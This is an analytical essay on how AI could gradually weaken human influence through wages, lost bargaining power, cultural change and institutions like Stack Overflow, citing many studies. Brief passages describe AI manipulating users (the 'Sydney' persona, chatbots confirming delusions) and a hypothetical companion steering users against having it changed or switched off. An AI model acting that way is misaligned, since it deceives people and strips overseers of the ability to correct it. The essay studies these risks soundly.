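Suppose a machine can translate 1,000 pages or design 100 circuit boards in a day, while a person can translate 10 pages or design a tenth of a board. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to translate 10 pages it could design a whole board, while she could design only a tenth of one in the time she takes. If she translates the 10 pages, the machine can design one more board. If a design sells for $50, her day's work is worth up to $50 to the machine's owner, who gains by hiring her at any wage below that.

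When a design sells for $5, her day's work is worth at most $5. She still has her comparative advantage, and the owner gains by hiring her for $4, but she can't live on that. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the price covers living costs. There may be no trade at all if supervising her or correcting her mistakes costs more than she saves.

The case for high wages is that machines may be scarce. Suppose a machine that can do one person's daily work costs $2 a day to run, but machines are so scarce that each could earn $500 a day in drug research. A company that uses one to handle complaints gives up that $500, and it spends the $2 either way, so it would rather pay a clerk anything up to $500 to do the job. The most it would pay her is therefore the machine's opportunity cost, meaning what the machine could earn elsewhere that day, which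 can be far above its running cost. Benzell and Fradkin make the same argument with people and ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* A vastly more capable being might still find it worthwhile to trade with ants, because its own time has other uses.

The $500 is only a ceiling, since people who want the same jobs can bid each other down. It also lasts only as long as machines are scarce. If a machine costs a few dollars a day to build and run but rents for $500, people will build more of them until the rent falls towards the cost. A shortage of chips, electricity or building permits could delay this for years.

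### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy as it approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do all the tasks that need less computing than some threshold, and only people can do the rest. The threshold keeps rising. The tasks complement each other, so having more of one makes the others more valuable.

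Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either does the same work. People earn more than machines as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Capital spreads over the tasks that machines can do, and people concentrate on the tasks that remain. As long as each human task gets less labour than each machine task gets capital, labour is the scarce input. With 10 units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that point, some people have to work on the same tasks as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

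The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to this economy. Capital is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks are moderate complements. The wage starts at 1, which is what a person produces without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
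| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost fivefold and then fall back to where they started. An economist who studied this economy up to the 70% mark would find that automation had always raised wages. With stronger complementarity, the fall is more abrupt. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages keep rising until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85% before that share reaches 91%.

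In reality capital grows, because automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises wages. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks always remain, but they collapse if machines eventually do everything, no matter how much people save.

The simulations cover four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise with output. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of the scenarios, puts output growth in this case at about 2% a year. In two other scenarios, machines learn every task within 20 years or within 5. Output grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves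 many hard tasks unautomated. Wages crash, then recover once capital accumulation has caught up with automation.

When wages collapse in the basic model, they fall only to what people could produce without machines. Adding a fixed supply of something like minerals makes the outlook worse, because growth stalls and wages still collapse. The outlook improves if machines also speed up research, because all incomes then rise, including wages. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do them.

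### The case for high wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, although he assumes that AGI will let machines do all work. In his model, any kind of work takes a finite amount of computing, and the supply of computing grows without limit. People may still do some work, because the computing needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

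Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. At first sight this contradicts comparative advantage, since people and machines might each be expected to specialize. But the number of machines grows and the number of people doesn't. If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, it would hold back everything else, so machines have to do that work too. Leaving aside supplementary work that only people do, output is then

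Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing that she saves. If it takes 50 units to replicate her work and each unit yields $4 of output, she earns $200. She still earns $200 when there is a thousand times as much computing, because the growth is in Q and leaves A unchanged. People in supplementary jobs can't escape this ceiling, because machines would take over their work if they charged more.

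Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way, and earn at least their old wages. A competitive economy already puts their work to its most valuable use, so total wages outside the zone can't be lower. When machines also do research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep growing, though more slowly than output, because better technology raises the value of the computing that each person's work saves.

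This is a serious argument, and it refutes the simple claim that wages must fall to nothing once machines can do everything. But it applies to workers as a group, so some could lose badly while others gain. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI needs land and energy, and its residents would have to outbid AI-run firms for them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that AGI would help to expand these supplies, and that even if it didn't, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, so the reply offers less reassurance to tenants than to landowners.

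Some people also expect customers to keep paying for a human touch. Restrepo doubts this and asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless system matched the world's best and knew the patient perfectly. Where customers do insist, the machine can't fully replace the human, so the ceiling doesn't apply.

Even if wages rise in the long run, they could fall sharply first. If computing is the scarce resource, machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task she could have moved to.

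Even on Restrepo's account, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, though this may take a while. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, ten billion brains have 100,000 to 10 million times the computing power of all those computers. If the supply of computing doubled every year, it would match the brains in 17 to 23 years. However, nobody knows whether AI systems need as much computing as a brain to do the same work.

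### The hand-loom weavers

Britain's cotton weavers were among the first large groups of workers to compete with a machine. The economic historian Robert Allen explains in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018) that automation first made them prosperous. When factories began to spin yarn by machine in the late eighteenth century, yarn became cheap and merchants needed many more people to weave it. The weavers' high pay then gave inventors a reason to develop the power loom, because each hour of labour it replaced was more expensive.

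According to the usual estimates, hand weavers of cotton earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, about 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but by much less. Most of the decline in earnings came before power looms were common (Britain had only about 14,000 in 1820), while people kept entering a trade that was easy to learn. The growth in looms to about 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850 then kept earnings from recovering.

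Employment fell much later than wages. Around 240,000 people wove cotton by hand in 1820, and roughly as many still did in 1830, when they earned less than a third of what weavers had earned in 1805. By 1850 there were about 43,000. So for at least ten years a count of jobs would have shown almost none of the disaster, as in the last row of the $2 example.

Buyers of cloth and factory owners gained long before workers in general did. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen reports that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. A weaver who was 20 in 1805 was 55 when the second period began, so the recovery mostly benefited his children and grandchildren.

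Workers benefited because factories, railways and offices still needed people. This matches Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, in which wages recover because machines still leave plenty of work for people. That history offers little guidance about an economy in which machines don't leave plenty of work.

### Employment since 2022

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to look for similar effects from AI. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could help with or take over, then compares employment in more and less exposed occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

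The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

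Firms mostly hired fewer young people and didn't dismiss more of them. Base pay has hardly moved, so for now employers seem to be adjusting hiring before pay. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Among firms observed since 2018, young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they account for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, the difference falls to 9 points and is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Education may explain the difference instead of AI, or AI may affect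 graduate occupations more because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates which allow for changes in firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

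Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think much of the blame belongs to remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, so firms that work remotely have less reason to hire them. Many of the same occupations are exposed to both AI and remote work. Rankings of occupations by the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of 0.77, and software developers are near the top of both.

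To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler use 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they consider either one alone, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. The remote-work effect means that about one in 20 hires of financial analysts, compared with carpenters, has gone to a senior person instead of a junior one.

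Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, and the 18-point difference fell only to 15. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one covers how many young people have jobs in American firms up to June 2026 and the other covers the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. But they point to different causes, and nobody has yet reconciled them.

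Other evidence mostly favours the sceptics:

- The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.
- Joshua Mask finds lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from AI exposure, as Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports.
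- Humlum and Vestergaard, whose work Lambert and Schindler cite, linked Danish surveys of AI use to official labour records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.
- EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* uses five measures of exposure and finds no clear disruption yet.
- EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young workers without degrees too, although their jobs are less exposed.

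Deming's point about timing is a good reason to doubt that AI started the decline, but it is weaker evidence that AI plays no part now, because the gap among young workers has kept widening long after most offices settled into remote work. The safest reading is that AI hasn't reduced overall employment but may be closing off some first jobs, though economists can't yet separate its effect from other causes. These findings don't show what would happen at 90% or 100% automation, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for a long time before they collapse.

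Displacement through reduced hiring is also especially hard to see as a boundary violation. A dismissed worker is notified, but a graduate who would have been hired in another year may never learn of the job she missed, and no one has done anything to her that she could object to.

### Losing the power to stop work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Labour has received about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because an employer needs their work. If AI systems replace that work, workers lose their income unless governments redistribute money to them, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. In the extreme case, companies might stop maintaining supply chains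 that people need to survive, because other business is more profitable.

AI can displace workers without anyone intending it. A firm that checks every decision with a person may lose to one that lets AI systems decide. Training an accountant takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human staff, but few such costs apply to AI.

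People also deliberately influence what firms do by striking, quitting, or refusing to join industries they consider harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI systems can do their members' jobs, and harmful industries to find capable AI workers easily. Today, a company whose plans disgust most engineers has to pay extra, recruit from a small pool and worry that staff might leave. It could avoid these problems by using AI engineers that don't object.

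The parcel company shows how this leverage disappears. Suppose each clerk brings in $300 a day and is paid $100, so the company makes $200 a day from her work. If the clerks strike, the company's loss depends on what a replacement costs.

| Daily cost of a replacement machine | Profit per clerk during the strike | What the strike costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| No machine available | $0 | $200 |
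| $250 | $50 | $150 |
| $120 | $180 | $20 |
| $100 | $200 | Nothing |

At $120 the company has no reason to replace the clerks, and they still earn $100. But they have already lost nine-tenths of their bargaining power, a loss that wage statistics wouldn't show.

The same problem affects Restrepo's optimistic case. Economists often describe today's economy with a formula that multiplies labour and capital. If labour's share is 60%, output falls by about 34% when half of all workers stop, and to zero when they all do. In Restrepo's long-run economy, human work is added to the work of machines, so a strike removes only what the strikers themselves produce. If wages are 1% of output, a strike by every worker reduces output by 1%, though each of them could still be earning twice what people earn today. Restrepo says that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI, whereas the economy would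 collapse if half of us stopped working now.

Even if economists are right that wages would stay high, people could lose one of their main ways of influencing the economy. They might keep others. Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing, and people with money can still boycott a company. But these alternatives depend on who owns capital and whether governments still answer to citizens.

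Respecting boundaries doesn't protect workers' power to stop work. Nobody forces the clerks back to their desks, breaks up their union or interferes with their decision to walk out. The company has no need to take away their right to strike, because a strike would no longer stop the work.

Workers' leverage may also be difficult to recover. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will make those skills worthless, which could be years before it does. People learn much of what they know in their first jobs, as Lambert and Schindler point out, so fewer openings for beginners today mean fewer experienced workers later. After twenty years of this, a country that wanted people to run its power grid or hospitals again would first need to find someone who could train them.

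## Cultural change when AI systems make and spread the culture

Besides skills, people learn words, songs, manners, religious beliefs and ideas about what makes a good life from one another. Kulveit and colleagues count all of this as culture. They argue that people could lose influence over culture much as they could over the economy, because AI systems may take over work that only people used to do.

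Some of the listed dangers involve deception, such as fake videos and propaganda bots. Boundary respect plus a rule of honesty would forbid those. The harder case is a culture that AI systems change openly, through stories people choose to read, recommendations they choose to follow and companions they choose to talk to.

### Why the most harmful ideas used to die out

Kulveit and colleagues take their account of culture from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study it as an evolutionary process. People produce many versions of a story or a habit and choose some to pass on. The versions that people copy most become common, whether or not they do any good. A recipe for preserving fish spreads because it feeds the people who use it, while a chain letter spreads because it threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't copy it.

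As long as only people could pass ideas on, there was a limit to how much harm an idea could do and still last. Suppose a doctrine tells its followers to refuse all medicine. Each year 40% of them die or leave, and each follower converts 0.3 new people on average. If there are n followers this year, next year there will be

n × (1 − 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.9n

A doctrine that loses about 650 of every thousand followers in ten years can last only if its followers convert people faster than it loses them. Communities with ruinous customs also tend to lose out to their neighbours, and the customs disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues describe these limits as an imperfect guardrail. They did not stop smoking from spreading, since most smokers live long enough to pass on the habit.

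Now suppose that AI systems also promote the doctrine and win it 100 converts a year, regardless of how many followers it has. The number of followers next year is 0.9n + 100, which settles at 1,000. At that point, 400 followers die or leave each year, while 300 people join because of other followers and 100 because of AI systems. The doctrine goes on harming people indefinitely. Somebody still has to run the AI systems, but it could be a company that profits from the converts and loses nothing when they die.

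### What AI systems could take over

Earlier technologies changed culture enormously without replacing the people who took part in it. The printing press changed how books spread, but people still had to write them, decide to print them and read them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in all these roles.

AI systems already make songs, pictures and stories, often more cheaply than people can and to each customer's taste. They can also select and summarize the news. As companions, they offer patience and affection that few people could keep up indefinitely. Nobody has to be forced to use any of this, but staying out gets harder as other people join in. Kulveit and colleagues think some parts of culture may become inaccessible without AI, much as most people can't deal with a court without a lawyer.

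AI systems would then influence which ideas survive. Ideas they can easily understand and reproduce would have an advantage, whatever their value to people. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in an unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B. This did little harm, and people still controlled the outcome, since companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

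Societies took years to learn to deal with spam and online radicalization. They may have less time to react in future, because AI systems could produce and test new slogans, conspiracy theories and addictive entertainment much faster than people learn to resist them.

The milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe resembles the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them. Human culture might likewise flourish on the margins of a culture made mostly by AI systems. The comparison illustrates the outcome, but it doesn't show that open competition alone could produce it, because settlers and governments marginalized these peoples largely by force.

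In the most extreme outcome, AI systems make culture mainly for each other and people can no longer follow it. The available evidence is about much earlier stages.

### How much new text AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate for the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran programs that detect patterns typical of AI writing and corrected the results for the programs' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

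That figure includes pages from long before chatbots existed, so the share of new text is higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined a July 2026 sample and found signs of AI writing on over a third of the English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. That result covers only pages with a publication date, which make up 10% to 15% of each sample, according to the Pew Research Center, which published the study. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at English-language articles and found that AI had written most of the text in 48% of new ones within two years of ChatGPT's release and in around half since early 2025, as Axios reports in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers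 online* (2026).

A reasonable but rough estimate is that between a third and a half of new English text on the public web is AI-generated. For old and new pages together, Bestvater and colleagues found 10% across all English pages, while Visokay and colleagues found 33% on pages entirely in English. Both teams used Common Crawl and had a detector in common. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for AI writing that detectors miss, but it is unclear whether this explains the threefold gap.

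Counting pages may also exaggerate how much AI text people read. Someone who clicked links at random would spend about 30% of her time on the roughly 900 most central sites, where Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages. The share was 27.5% on the least central sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and about 6% on American government and university sites (.gov and .edu).

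AI text's effects on content are milder than many people fear. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common worries about AI text and found evidence for only two, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*: the range of meanings had narrowed and the tone had become more positive. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), reports no statistically significant evidence that AI text makes the web less accurate or less varied in style.

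### Words that people pick up from chatbots

AI writing could fill the web without changing how people use language. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested for such a change by studying speech, where people can't simply paste in what a chatbot wrote. The current version covers podcasts up to April 2026. The researchers searched only the 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted for words that ChatGPT uses much more than people do, such as "delve".

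Yakura and colleagues also estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They combined other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, weighting them so that the mixture rose and fell with "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the mixture predicted. The increase was about 31% in business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise.

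An experiment with 496 people suggests how AI systems can change the way people speak. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

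*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trend at machine-learning conferences, where words such as "significant" became more common in talks as well as abstracts. Conference speakers often prepare their wording, though, so the podcasts are better evidence of a change in speaking habits.

Use of "delve" later fell, and by early 2026 it was about 15% lower in science and technology podcasts than the mixture predicted. Journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it so as not to sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels.

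So people can reverse a small cultural change, at least when they notice it and dislike it. In the experiment, hardly anyone noticed the change. Whether people say "mug" or "cup" matters little, but they might pick up assumptions and values from chatbots just as unknowingly. Yakura and colleagues raise that possibility but don't test it.

### What people like in a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with chatbots that could leave people "situationally disempowered", a narrower idea than humanity losing control of society. A person is situationally disempowered when her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her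 into ranking jobs above wildlife, or write a letter for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

The study covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for distortion occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% of those about software development.

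Even rare problems affect many people at this scale. If the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort beliefs.

Confirming a delusion is arguably dishonest, so a rule of honesty might already cover it. Other cases are better examples of open and voluntary change. Some users asked Claude what to write to a partner and sent the answer word for word. A few regretted it later, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

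Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

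This matters for cultural selection because companies often use people's preferences to train the next model. If users reward a chatbot for making decisions for them, later chatbots may do it more, even though nobody intended that. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this process with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

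Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. When the study came out, two of its four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

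### Why these numbers don't measure control

People can still control what they read when AI writes most of it. An editor could have AI write every article in her newspaper but pick the subjects herself, throw away half the drafts and change course when readers complain. At a rival newspaper, journalists might write every word themselves but cover only what a recommendation algorithm is likely to promote. A perfect detector would report 100% AI text at the first newspaper and 0% at the second, although people have more say over the first. Kulveit and colleagues expect more creators to end up like the rival's journalists as AI systems make up more of the audience.

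Existing AI detectors can't conclusively show who wrote even a single text. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

The study of Claude has a different gap. It examines one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether a person is slowly ceasing to form her own opinions or has only handed over chores she never cared about. Sharma and colleagues themselves point out that losing a skill doesn't have to disempower anyone. Most people who use satellite navigation can't steer by the stars, but they still get where they want to go.

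A better test of control would be whether people who dislike a cultural change can undo it. They apparently could with the word "delve", but that is a tiny example. Nobody has run a comparable test for religious beliefs, political loyalties or ideas about raising children, which matter far more to a society's future.

### Whether changing someone's preferences crosses a boundary

Undercutting a translator's prices clearly respects her boundary, but it is less clear whether cultural influence respects people's boundaries. A story or a conversation scores 0 bits under Critch's formula for infiltration, because it reaches people through their perceptions. But Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022) describes allowing someone else to change your preferences as a profound vulnerability and "a kind of boundary opening". On that view, cultural influence reaches a person's interior, and it is a violation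 unless the person properly let it in.

Critch has no settled account of when that is proper. There are rules for beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, which gives the right degree of confidence in a claim after new evidence. An AI system could follow those rules when it tells people things. Critch knows of no equivalent for preferences, and he asks where one could come from, if not from the preferences people already have.

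Suppose a retired teacher sees friends five evenings a week and talks to an AI companion on the other two. The companion never pretends to be human and never urges her to stay in. Each year she wants one more evening with it, and after five years she no longer sees her friends. She says she is happy. She made each decision herself, but the result would have horrified her at the start.

If her earlier preferences are the standard, the companion violated her boundary. But by the same standard, an AI tutor violates a man's boundary if its history lessons gradually rid him of his contempt for a neighbouring people and he would have refused the lessons had he known their effect. If later preferences are the standard, both changes are acceptable, and so is any change thorough enough to make people approve of it afterwards. Asking only whether each decision was free gives the same verdict on the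 teacher as the infiltration formula, and it leaves out what worried her earlier self.

Requiring people to notice and approve each influence wouldn't work either. Almost no one in the synonym experiment noticed, and people pick up words and tastes from friends just as unknowingly. Critch sees this openness to influence as useful, since people who come to want similar things cooperate more easily. He compares it to how cells in an embryo open and close channels between them as they build a body. He hopes the principles behind this will show when people should let others influence their preferences, but for now it is only an analogy.

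Consent is even harder to establish for people who avoid chatbots. Yakura and colleagues simulated a population in which one well-connected source always used the same word. The word spread to people who had no contact with the source, because others passed it on. Someone who has never used a chatbot may therefore have picked up its habits from her friends.

Critch's account does suggest one firmer limit, which is that AI systems must not interfere too much with people's thinking about whether to correct those systems. An AI companion that made its users unwilling to have it changed or switched off might violate that condition, even if every conversation were honest and welcome. But judging what counts as "too much" again requires a standard for acceptable influence, and Critch doesn't supply one.

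### Whether every generation loses its culture anyway

Each generation has seen younger people abandon its music, manners and beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If we don't regard our ancestors as victims of a catastrophe, even though they would have disliked much of what we value, it may seem arbitrary to object when the next change comes from AI systems.

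The usual reply is that earlier successors were human. They needed food, sleep, company and care in childhood, so a culture that failed to provide these things couldn't last. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that even the cruellest past societies depended on people, which left people some influence, and that societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

This reply doesn't make the older generation's loss any smaller. Shared needs protect the species from the worst cultures, but they do little to preserve any particular way of life. A grandmother whose religion dies out loses it whether her grandchildren turn to another faith or to an AI companion. Humans have also suppressed the languages and customs of many other peoples, despite having the same needs.

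A stronger version of the reply concerns who gains influence when the old lose it. Ordinarily their children do, so people as a whole keep as much influence as they had. If AI systems came to make, choose and pass on most of the culture, the young would lose influence along with the old. This version is compatible with the objection's claim that change itself is no catastrophe, because it depends on whether any later generation of people could change the culture again.

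AI systems learned from human writing, so a defender of AI culture might argue that they are our successors too. But learning from human writing doesn't give them human needs. Later models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, so the human share of what they inherit can shrink.

The reply proves only a limited amount today, because AI-made culture still depends on people. An AI-written song spreads only if listeners want to hear it again, and a company that sells a chatbot needs subscribers. This dependence protects people only as far as they want what is good for them, which was also true when all songwriters were human. The difference between AI-made and human-made culture would become much larger if AI systems became the main audience, or if the organizations that run them no longer needed the public's money or attention.

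## Institutions that stop needing people

Courts, newspapers, universities, tax offices and volunteer websites all depend on people's work, money or attention. Institutional substitution happens when AI systems replace people in that work. Some institutions decline because people take their questions or business to an AI system instead. Others continue with AI systems doing the work, and have less reason to respond to what people want.

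### How Stack Overflow lost its questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask technical questions and volunteers answer them. Other users vote on the answers and correct them. Since 2008 the site has collected about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which anyone can search.

From November 2022, programmers could ask ChatGPT instead of posting on Stack Overflow. ChatGPT's effect on the site is hard to measure because weekly posts were already falling by about 7,000 each year. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) therefore compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two are its Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university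 and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, the estimated fall averaged 15% over the first six months and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. To illustrate the calculation, if posts fell by a third on Stack Overflow and by a tenth on the comparison sites, Stack Overflow would have 0.67/0.90, or about 74%, of the posts it would have had if it had followed the others, so the estimated effect would be a fall of 26%.

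Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% fall as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some people probably took mathematics questions to ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, though that estimate is statistically less certain. Using a different method, Burtch and colleagues estimated in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that posts fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

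The comparison stops working after mid-2023, when capable models became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics. For later years there are only counts, which PPC Land (2026) took from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,000 |

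Programmers asked fewer than 1,000 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Monthly counts vary by a few hundred depending on when someone runs the query. They also leave out deleted questions, so the real decline is probably steeper.

AI isn't the only cause of the decline. Questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and the site had long been unfriendly to beginners. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content mean the later fall can't be blamed on AI alone. But questions then fell by 92% in three years, and the early comparison shows that ChatGPT had a large effect before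 most of that fall.

### Which questions disappeared

Losing questions to chatbots might have helped the community if only the dull ones had gone. Knowledge at Wharton describes research that points this way. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

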